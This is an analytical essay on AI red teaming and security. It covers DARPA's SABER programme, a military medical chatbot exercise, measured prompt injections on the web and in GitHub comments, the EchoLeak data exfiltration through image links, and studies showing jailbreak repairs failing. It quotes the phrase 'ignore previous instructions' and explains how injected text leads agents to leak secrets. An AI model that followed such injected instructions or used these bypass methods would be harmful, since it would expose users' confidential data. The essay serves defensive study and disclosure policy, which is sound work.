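In March 2025, DARPA launched Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme to test whole machines. According to its official page, *SABER*, nobody had demonstrated attacks on battlefield AI in practice in operational settings, so the security risks "remain largely unknown". The programme is meant to build a model red team that the Defense Department can copy.

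*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation by the programme's manager, reports that the department had no testing ground for AI red teams, no adequate tools or procedures for them, and no guidelines for certifying them. The new red team will combine companies, government laboratories and military operators. Its members will use physical objects, adversarial examples, hacking and electronic warfare, which includes jamming and deceiving sensors. An attack counts only if it affects the AI, so the team may use hacking only as a way to reach the model.

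The plan has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle on rough terrain. The vehicle may have cameras, heat sensors, GPS, radar and laser scanners. In the second, the team tries to make a drone fail in missions such as reconnaissance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the team must consider several sensors at once, and that a person will supervise the machine. Large language models are out of scope.

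DARPA will score the red team with the formula

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C),

where P is the machine's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a standard scale, and the θs are weights that add up to one. If a vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and manages 12 under attack, P is 0.6. DARPA wants R to be 40 percent above its starting value by the fourth experiment.

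The team could reach that goal without doing any more damage. Suppose the weights are equal, and P, T and C start at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, which gives R = 1.43. If the team lowers T to 0.3 and C to 0.4 while P stays at 0.8, R rises 40 percent to 2.0. An easier attack is a greater threat, but a commander would also want to know P on its own.

Bastian hypothesizes that a red team with the new tools and techniques will assess systems better than a team without them. The published plan compares the red team with its own first attempt, so some of the improvement could come from spending nine months getting to know one vehicle. A second team with the same time and access but only older tools would be a fairer comparison.

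SABER's red team will give feedback to the machines' developers, but making the machines more robust is outside the programme's scope, so SABER doesn't plan to measure whether any repairs work.

Work began almost a year after the launch. HigherGov (2026), a site that tracks government contracts, lists 51 bids and a contract that runs from February 1, 2026 to January 31, 2028. DARPA awarded $3.9 million to BAE Systems, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), and $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin, according to BidPulsar. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

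SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* reports that the programme starts with four months of planning. If the programme started in February 2026, the ground-vehicle exercise would run from about June 2026 to early 2027. DARPA had published no results by early December 2026, so there is no public evidence on whether the laboratory attacks work on military vehicles in the field.

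### Chatbots in military medicine

The Defense Department has published more about a test of language models, which SABER excludes. In January 2025 its Chief Digital and AI Office announced the results of a crowdsourced exercise it had run with Humane Intelligence, which also worked on NIST's unpublished study. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts from the military compared three popular language models for two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. They reported over 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases.

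The office planned to use the findings to write policy and to build test sets for judging future products. Clinicians are well placed to notice a summary that leaves out an allergy, which a security expert might miss, but they are less likely to think of what a foreign intelligence service would try. The announcement counted security flaws and biases together and didn't say how many attempts were made, so the 800 findings don't measure how secure any of the models was. Since the participants tested proposed uses, the exercise couldn't show what happens when a tired medic relies on a summary in the field.

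### Who decides what to test

A good test changes little if nobody has the authority to require it or act on the result. *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies report on AI testing in the US Air Force and Space Force, found that nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the two service chiefs had the authority to change how the whole department tested AI. In 2022 the department had given the commander of a test unit an additional role as chief of AI test and operations, but without enough authority to make the changes the National Academies committee wanted.

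The committee recommended appointing a general or senior civilian with money, staff and delegated powers. As a precedent, it cited the Air Force chief of staff's decision to put one senior general in charge of experimentation, as a 2015 National Academies study had recommended. The committee considered the result a great success.

For traditional hardware, the military sets performance figures during design and checks the finished product against them. This works less well for a model that developers keep retraining on data from the field. Each new version needs regression tests because it may be worse than the last, particularly if an enemy has poisoned the data. The National Academies therefore recommend testing throughout a system's life, with designers, testers and operators working together much more closely than before.

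Testers who help to build a system may become less willing to fail it. The researchers who designed image defences were poor judges of their own work, and people running a military programme to a deadline have stronger reasons for optimism. The Defense Department's independent check is the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, one of SABER's partners. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people.

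### Few trials and secret results

Realistic military tests are expensive, so few are run. DARPA says each SABER experiment will last at least seven days. If a team attacked a drone on ten flights a day for a week and never made it fail, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 4 percent per flight. That estimate would apply only to those attacks, in that terrain and weather, and it falls far short of the very high reliability that engineers expect of aircraft controls. Simulators can supply thousands more flights, but these are still laboratory tests, and someone has to check the simulator against real flights.

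Secrecy makes it harder to learn from the trials that do take place. Participants in SABER's exercises need a security clearance at the SECRET level or above, and DARPA must approve any publication. These rules make sense because an enemy could use a published flaw in deployed drones long before the military had repaired them all. But a manufacturer of civilian vehicles with similar sensors can't learn from a classified report, and outside researchers can't check its statistics as they can check those of Wang and colleagues. DARPA could release the number of trials, the kinds of sensor involved and the average loss of performance without describing any attack, but it has not said whether it will.

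The red team also has to guess what a real enemy would do, because a foreign military has good reason to keep its best methods secret until a war. SABER partly addresses this by varying how much the red team knows, from full access to the machine's design to almost none. Full access is a more reasonable assumption for a military drone than for a private car, since an enemy may capture the drone and take it apart. Even with full access, the testers still don't know which methods the enemy has developed.

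## Attacks in use, and whether finding flaws first helps

Military testers have to guess what an enemy will do, but anyone can study some of the attacks on commercial AI systems. Studying them helps show whether red teams test the right things, and is needed to judge whether finding and fixing flaws first leaves attackers with fewer ways in.

### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and documents, and reported it in January 2025. The flaw, described in Microsoft's notice CVE-2025-32711, became known as EchoLeak. An outsider only had to send an email, and the user didn't have to click on anything. If the user later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve that email together with confidential documents and follow the email's instructions. It then put confidential text into the web address of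 an image, and the user's browser sent the text out when it tried to load the image.

The attack got past a filter for prompt injections, a rule that removed outside links, and a restriction on where images could come from. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and published the notice in June 2025. Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers. If none were affected, the researchers found the flaw before any attacker did, but nobody knows whether an attacker would have found it.

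### Instructions planted on websites

Researchers can't access private mailboxes, so most measurements of real prompt injection come from public pages. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases like "ignore previous instructions", then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and articles about prompt injection. They also searched two catalogues of internet-connected machines.

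They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Common Crawl contained 12,075 of them, or about ten per million addresses. Those were on 285 of 24.8 million sites. People mostly copied injections from one another, and 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the cases. About 70 percent of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers don't display.

Few of these texts were meant to steal from anyone. About 4,000 were instructions to AI systems not to use a site's content, 3,000 were meant to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 were meant to improve someone's reputation. Of the Common Crawl pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 percent already contained an injection then.

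Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. The rate was highest, at 8 percent, for small models given the page as plain text, which doesn't show that the instruction was invisible to human visitors. In six cases, a model identified the injection and obeyed it anyway. Some of the low rates are misleading because the longer formats often exceeded a model's capacity, so it produced no usable summary. The models also had no tools, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an agent would have done harm.

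Google scanned several editions of the same archive and published its results in April 2026. It filtered pages by phrase, had its Gemini model classify them, and checked the remainder by hand. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and a few instructions to steal data or delete a user's files. Most of the malicious instructions looked like experiments by individual site owners, and Google thought the file-deleting commands were unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no counts, so it could have grown from a very small base.

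Some injections have a commercial purpose. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the first case it had observed of a web page that used hidden instructions to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

### Attacks on coding agents

The clearest evidence of deliberate attacks comes from GitHub, where developers store software and discuss changes to it. Many projects there use AI agents to sort bug reports and review proposed changes. Anyone with an account can file a report, and the agents may hold passwords or be able to run commands. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million reports, proposed changes and comments for text that agents receive but GitHub hides from human readers.

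They confirmed 2,281 cases of hidden text aimed at AI, but only 43 were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items. Two-thirds of the rest were notes written to coordinate a project's own agents. Telling attacks from harmless text took a lot of manual work. Of the 1,019 items that an AI classifier had labelled as attacks, only 32 were attacks, and the classifier had given the other 11 attacks a different label.

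The attacks were rare but often well prepared. More than half targeted a specific agent that the project ran, and 19 targeted projects run by large AI and technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine included the names of the agent's real tools or output fields, so their writers had read the project's configuration first. The most common goal, in 19 cases, was to steal passwords or other secrets. There were fewer attackers than attacks, because one account planted the same bait in eleven of its own projects to make visiting agents promote it. Some of the other attackers may have been researchers, because Nakibly and Babo counted unlabelled tests as attacks if they could have done harm.

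Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them. No attack worked after they removed the hidden comments from the text. They did not establish whether any attack had succeeded against the agent it was written for.

### How real attackers compare with testers

In 2022, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued that research on attacking machine learning had moved away from practice. Part of their paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, examined phishing pages that had confused a company's image-based detector. The attackers had used simple tricks such as blurring or cropping a logo, and showed no sign of having calculated anything about the detector's model.

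The 2026 measurements mostly fit that description. Testers run automated searches with hundreds of queries per goal, while most people who plant instructions on websites copy a template and leave it there for years. Google looked for data-stealing prompts that researchers had published in 2025 and did not find them in significant numbers. A static test therefore imitates most injections on the public web today fairly well.

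That doesn't make adaptive tests unrealistic. Researchers who search public pages for known phrases will mostly find crude attacks, because a careful attacker would avoid those phrases, show the text only to AI visitors, or send it privately to one victim. Nakibly and Babo searched for hidden text instead, and more than a fifth of the attacks they found were tailored to the target. Attackers who tailor their attacks are a greater threat to a law firm's email assistant than pranksters who post on public websites.

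Attackers can also target the software around the model. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers tracked more than 1,500 AI-related vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, over half of them in the software that coordinates agents. Attackers had exploited only a handful of these, and none before disclosure. Most of the flaws exploited that year were in conventional products, such as content management systems and network equipment.

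### The speed of both sides

*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published by Google Threat Intelligence Group in September 2026, covers software in general. It reports that vendors and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. The number that attackers exploited rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to about 18 a month in 2026.

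Most of the increase was in the exploitation of flaws that were already public, which rose from about 2.5 a month in 2025 to about 7 a month in 2026. Exploitation of zero-days, flaws the vendor did not yet know about, rose from about 8 a month to about 11, although August 2026 alone had 22. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to compare patched and unpatched versions of a program and work out what the patch repaired.

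An AI agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and the flaw became public in February 2026. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that one group of attackers was using it within four days and five more within a week. Although defenders had found the flaw first, customers who took more than a few days to install the fix may have been worse off than if nobody had found it.

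Data from the security company VulnCheck look better for defenders. About 23 percent of the flaws exploited in the first half of 2026 showed signs of exploitation on or before the day of disclosure, down from 29 percent in 2025. But the median time from disclosure to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted nearly 500 exploited flaws in six months. Google counted 141 in eight months, so the two must use very different criteria, and trends within each data set are more reliable than comparisons between them.

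### A simple model of running out of flaws

Whether finding flaws first reduces attacks depends on how many flaws the system has. Suppose an email assistant has 60 flaws, all equally easy to find, and its owner repairs 50. Those repairs remove 83 percent of an attacker's opportunities. If the assistant has 1,000 flaws, the same 50 repairs remove only 5 percent.

The effect on the attacker's chance of success can be smaller still, because the attacker needs only one flaw. If an attacker has an independent chance f of finding each of r remaining flaws, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^r, the same formula as for repeated attempts. The table uses f = 1 percent.

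| Flaws at the start | Left after 50 repairs | Opportunities lost | Chance of finding at least one, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 83% | 45% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A more skilled attacker, with a 10 percent chance of finding each flaw, would still have a 65 percent chance of getting in through one of the last ten.

A system's owner can estimate how many flaws it has from the overlap between the flaws that independent teams find. If one team finds 50 flaws and another finds 30, and every flaw is equally easy to find, the teams should have about 25 in common if the system has 60 in total, but only one or two if it has 1,000.

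Some flaws are easier to find than others. Two teams will both tend to find the easy ones, so an estimate of the total number of flaws based on their overlap will be too low. Repairs are also more valuable if the same flaws are easy for attackers to find. Even if thousands of obscure flaws remain, repairing the 50 most obvious ones could stop most attackers. The overlap between what testers and attackers find therefore matters more than the total number of flaws.

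Repairs also have to last and reach users. If testers find 83 percent of the flaws an attacker would find, but 30 percent of the repairs fail or never get installed, the repairs remove only 58 percent of the attacker's opportunities.

### Evidence from ordinary software

Software researchers have argued for two decades about whether finding flaws first helps. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla pointed out that publishing a flaw harms users who haven't patched, so searching for flaws is worthwhile only if attackers would probably have found them anyway. He used a public vulnerability database to examine four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. If the supply of flaws was running out, reports about each release should have become less frequent as it aged. He found no clear sign of this and could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.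 The database was a weak source because it recorded when someone reported a flaw but often not when a programmer had introduced it.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter collected better data for *Milk or Wine* (2006). They traced 140 vulnerabilities in the OpenBSD operating system through 7.5 years of source code to find out when each had entered the program. Sixty-two percent were already in the study's starting version. Reports of these old flaws became significantly less frequent over time, so repairs apparently did reduce the number left to find, though slowly. Half of the old flaws that people eventually reported had survived at least 2.6 years after the starting version. OpenBSD is also a favourable case, since its developers are known for auditing their code.

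Two studies in 2017 tried to measure the overlap directly. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND obtained records of more than 200 exploits for flaws that their owners had kept secret. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7 percent of the flaws in such a collection, and a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other open software. They estimated that 15 to 20 percent of browser flaws were discovered independently at least twice. About 20 percent of Android flaws were rediscovered within 90 days.

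The two rates differ partly because they describe different groups of flaws. RAND's flaws came from people who sell or use exploits and would try to keep those that others were unlikely to find. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports to developers, often from people using similar tools on the same new code. RAND's data come closer to showing how often defenders find the flaws that attackers hold, which is what an owner wants to know, but they came from a single source. On that evidence, finding flaws first protects users mainly from ordinary attackers and does little against a well-funded group with a secret collection of flaws.

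### What AI-driven discovery changes

Both studies measured how often people found the same flaws at a time when skilled labour was scarce. AI systems can now search the same code many times cheaply. If a program has a limited number of serious flaws, defenders could find them all in months instead of years, at least in old code that developers rarely change.

So far the supply of flaws looks large. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, which uses its models to look for flaws in important software. Poireault reports that only 126 of these had become published vulnerabilities by mid-2026, and that attackers had exploited one of those. The gap suggests that checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them, although some findings may be duplicates, minor or wrong. In VulnCheck's wider count, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws,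 or 1.3 percent, roughly the same as the rate for all flaws.

AI could also increase the overlap, because attackers and defenders who run the same models on the same code are more likely to notice the same flaws. That would make early repair more valuable and an unrepaired flaw more dangerous. There is little evidence of this yet. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports figures from Contrast Security, which sells such tools. Low agreement could mean that there are many flaws and each tool finds different ones, or that many of the findings are false.

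Attackers are using AI too. In May 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported what Google called the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop an exploit for an unknown flaw. The group planned to use the exploit widely but made mistakes, and Google told the vendor, which issued a patch. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by November, Google had observed attackers using teams of AI agents to speed up break-ins. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity thinks AI discovery of flaws currently helps defenders more than attackers. His view is plausible for companies that repair software quickly, or run it on their own servers as Microsoft does with Copilot, but much less plausible for customers who patch once a quarter.

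For language models, there is even less sign that flaws are becoming scarcer. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' 2026 contest were still finding successful attacks at a steady rate when it ended, although many of these may have been variations on a few tricks.

### Whether repairs to a model last

Developers usually repair a model by training it on attacks that worked. News reports in November 2026 went further than the underlying research when they suggested that training on a larger collection of attacks could make agents easier to hijack.

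He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, collected attacks on two small models with two automated tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. On the Qwen model, PISmith broke 69 percent of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33 percent and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. On the Llama model the collections were nearly equal, at 1,783 and 1,671. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model on each collection in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by having the model imitate correct behaviour. They then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks. The table gives the result for the most successful attack and the share of 97 ordinary tasks each agent completed.

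| Model and training | Tasks hijacked, RL-Hammer data | Tasks hijacked, PISmith data | Ordinary tasks completed, RL-Hammer data | Ordinary tasks completed, PISmith data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 55% | 61% |
| Qwen, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 49% | 54% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 30% | 26% |
| Llama, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 15% | 16% |

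The larger collection gave a worse result in three of the four comparisons, but in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks. Even for 19 against 11, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about −1 to 41 percentage points, treating the two results as independent. The agent that did worse in that comparison also completed more ordinary tasks, so the other agent may have been harder to hijack partly because it gave up more easily.

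The training probably helped, whichever collection the researchers used. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) notes that they chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen. They also compared collections from two different tools, so the experiment can't show that adding attacks to a collection makes it worse. Testing that would require training copies of one model on random samples of different sizes from the same collection.

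He and colleagues think this happened because the tools kept rewording a few tricks. The researchers used a language model to describe how each attack worked, then measured how well the tricks in a collection could account for a separate set of attacks. By this measure, both tools' collections stopped improving early. The researchers then built a third tool, which is rewarded for working attacks that use an unfamiliar trick, and combined it with a new training method. Attacks on the resulting agents succeeded on at most 10 percent of the 40 tasks, even when attackers had about 250 tries, and Qwen completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before training. However, the researchers were testing their own defence, and many defences have looked good in their designers' tests.

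In the main experiment, training made both models worse at ordinary tasks. Before training, Qwen completed 62 percent of these tasks and Llama 40 percent, and all eight trained versions completed fewer. Llama completed less than half as many after it learned by imitation. He et al. suggest that an agent can learn to stop whenever a document contains something that sounds like an order.

Researchers have also tested whether a repair covers attacks that resemble the ones in training. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion found in 2024 that putting harmful requests into the past tense raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 1 to 88 percent, with 20 attempts per request. Developers had trained the model to refuse these requests, but that training often failed when the tense changed. Adding past-tense examples to the training data largely stopped the attack on a smaller model, although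 too many of them made it refuse harmless questions.

Alwin Peng and colleagues had better results the same year with a separate filter. They took one example of each kind of jailbreak, had a language model write many variations, and trained the filter on those. The filter cut success rates by a factor of more than 240 for jailbreaks similar to the examples and more than 15 for less similar ones. But the attackers didn't adapt to the filter. OpenAI's experiments with GPT-Red suggest that training against an attacker who keeps learning produces more durable protection.

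Later changes can also undo a repair. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further training on an ordinary set of harmless instructions raised a small Llama 2 model's rate of answering harmful requests from under 1 percent to about 16 percent, even though nobody had tried to weaken it. A company should therefore rerun the security tests after adapting a model to its own business, even if the original developer's tests went well.

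### Removing access instead of repairing the model

The owner of an email assistant can also limit what a deceived model can do. Training removes some of an unknown number of working attacks. If the assistant can send mail only to approved addresses, attacks that depend on sending mail elsewhere become harmless, including those no tester has found. In the simple model of 1,000 flaws, this restriction could protect the user better than repairing 50 of them.

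The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an association of AI developers, explains the principle with a similar assistant. A thief can steal data only if the agent has access to private data, reads material from strangers, and can send information out, all at once, so removing any one of these stops the theft. The owner could have the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, limit which messages it can search, or restrict where it can send mail. Each option takes away something users want.

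The owner also has to know every route by which data can leave the system. In EchoLeak, the confidential text left through an image that the browser loaded automatically, so restricting only the assistant's email-forwarding tool would not have stopped the attack. Finding such overlooked routes is a good use of a red team, and closing one is usually an ordinary software repair that testers can check.

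Another fix that doesn't change the model is to remove hidden comments from a GitHub page before an agent reads it. This stopped all 43 of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo replayed and took almost no computation. But it would also delete the notes that many projects use to coordinate their own agents, and attackers could move their instructions into visible text, where people could notice them more easily.

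Limits on a model's access make each new attack less urgent, but a deceived model can still mislead its user, so developers have reason to keep training it. Adam Gavish of Google's security team writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

### Whether to publish attacks

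In 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues described extracting passwords from coding agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub, using only text that any outsider could post. According to Guan, all three companies paid bounties, but none published a security advisory or gave the flaw a CVE number. This left customers who had locked their software to an older version without official notice that they needed to update, and makers of similar agents without an official warning to check their own.

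Companies have arguments for not disclosing flaws. A company may fix a hosted model before anyone could read an advisory, and the numbering system was designed for flaws in a particular version of a program, so it is poorly suited to an attack that works on a model one time in fifty. Publication can also help attackers. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş studied 18 previously secret software flaws in 2012 and found that the volume of attacks using them rose by up to 100,000 times after disclosure. Published attacks on language models may remain useful for longer, because many have no complete fix and often work on other companies' models.

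The main argument for publishing attacks is that it makes companies act. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that disclosure made a software vendor almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Other developers can also use published attacks to test their own products, and outsiders can use them to check a claim that a flaw has been fixed. Google did not find the published 2025 prompts in wide use on the web, which suggests that, for prompt injection, publication had not yet helped attackers much by early 2026.

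These arguments apply to different parts of a report. Customers need to know which versions a flaw affected, what an attacker could have done, when it was fixed and whether they need to act. Other developers need enough detail about the type of attack to test for it. Neither group usually needs the exact text of a working attack on the first day. When a company can repair a service centrally, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, it can publish most of the details soon afterwards without exposing its own customers. The BeyondTrust case suggests that customers who must install a repair themselves may have less than four days to do so.
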